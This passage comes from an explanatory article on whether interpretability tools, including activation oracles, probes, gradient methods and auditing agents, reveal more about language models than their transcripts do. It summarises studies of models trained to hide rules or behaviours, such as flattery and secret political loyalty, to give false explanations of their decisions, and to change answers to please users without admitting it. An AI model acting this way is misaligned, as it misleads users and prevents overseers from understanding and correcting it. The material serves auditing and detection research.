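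The comparison has limits. Nobody knows the highest achievable AUC, since some edits may have effects that no one could predict without trying them. Researchers also use the tools mostly where they can't run such a test, for example to check whether a model has evaluation awareness that doesn't appear in its output. Anthropic includes such findings in the reports it publishes with new models. Karvonen and colleagues write that most of these case studies lack a comparison with the transcript, so readers can't tell how much the tool added. They recommend treating causal claims based on tool outputs only as "suggestive evidence".

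### What activation oracles read

*Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* (2026) identifies two ways an activation oracle can answer correctly without detecting anything hidden in the activations. First, it can reconstruct the nearby words and answer from those, which adds nothing for an analyst who has the transcript. Oracles can do this because developers train them partly to predict the text before or after a given activation, according to Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*. Second, an oracle is itself a capable language model, so it may answer from its own general knowledge.

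A longer write-up, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, describes tests on models from the Qwen3 family. In the clearest test, the researchers found 54 short passages, such as "No, because it's a", that a model had written both for a complete problem and for one that lacked necessary information. The oracle gave the same answer for both problems in 53 of the 54 cases and never identified what was missing.

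Another test used responses in which the model had changed its answer to suit the user without admitting it. The oracle separated these responses from honest ones with an AUC of 0.60. With only ten prompts of each kind, this is less than one standard error above chance. A probe trained on the same activations reached 0.77, but the researchers scored it on its own training data. Neither figure shows that the activations reveal this behaviour.

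An analyst can check whether an oracle is answering from its own knowledge by asking it the same questions without any activations. When the researchers asked about topics that Chinese models censor, the oracle sometimes revealed more without activations than with them. This control serves the same purpose as the randomised network does for a probe, and the researchers recommend making it standard.

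Oracles did outperform a language model that saw only the text on tasks closer to their training. When the researchers pushed a model's activations slightly towards the concept of a pirate, the oracle detected a change that the language model did not detect from the text. The oracle also scored 45% at recovering the word before an activation, against 19.5% for a language model that saw only the same fragment of text. On a test of choosing among four reasons why a model had changed its line of reasoning, the oracle was right 66% of the time and the language model 47%, but the test had only 15 questions, so the gap is about three answers.

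Better training may help. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and gave the oracle activations from more layers. They report that the oracle became much more pleasant to use but only marginally more capable. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) points out that an oracle also answers in a plain sentence, with no sign of how certain the answer is. One partial remedy is to ask the same question several times and keep the answer only if enough of the replies agree.

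### Where tools have beaten the transcript

Tools have done better on models that researchers trained to have a secret. In *Pando*, Zhong, Muhamed and colleagues (2026) trained 720 small language models to make yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to buy a car, by hidden rules that used one to four of ten facts. Some also learned to explain their rule truthfully, some to give a false explanation, and some learned no explanation. An AI agent saw ten of each model's decisions and had to predict others.

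When a model's explanation of its decision was truthful, reading it worked at least as well as any tool. When the explanation was false or missing, tools based on gradients, which measure how much a small change in each fact would alter the model's output, raised accuracy by three to five percentage points. Sparse autoencoders and two other kinds of tool gave no reliable benefit. Their outputs mostly reflected which facts were in the input, while gradients better identified the facts that drove the decision.

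Zhong and colleagues also proved a limit on what any tool can add. Let $D$ be the decisions the agent has seen, $V$ the model's own explanation, $W$ the tool's output, $X$ a new case and $Y$ the model's decision on it. If $\mathrm{Acc}^*$ is the best accuracy anyone could achieve with the listed information about the model, then

$$0\le \mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V,W)-\mathrm{Acc}^*(D,V)\le\sqrt{\tfrac12\,I(Y;W\mid D,V,X)}$$

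$I$ is the mutual information, which measures how much knowing $W$ reduces the uncertainty about $Y$ for someone who already has everything else. If the tool only repeats what is in the transcript, $I$ is zero and so is the possible gain. The lower limit is zero because an ideal reader can ignore a useless tool, though Gemini's results show that real readers don't always ignore it.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports mixed results for tools that inspect or alter activations. It used 56 models, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret political loyalty. An AI investigator could chat with a model and then had ten guesses at its behaviour. The tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% for one group of models, which had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but the rate stayed at about 34% for models that had learned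 it from example conversations. Across all the models, the best tool used another AI model to write varied openings for the target model to continue, without examining the target's internals. It raised the success rate from 35.5% to 58.0%.

Karvonen and colleagues suggest why tools can help with implanted secrets but not with everyday behaviour. Training a model to hide a particular word, for example, can make that word show up in its activations even when it isn't in the prompt, so an analyst can look for words that seem out of place. The misleading names in the random-number function were already in the prompt, where anyone reading the transcript could see them.
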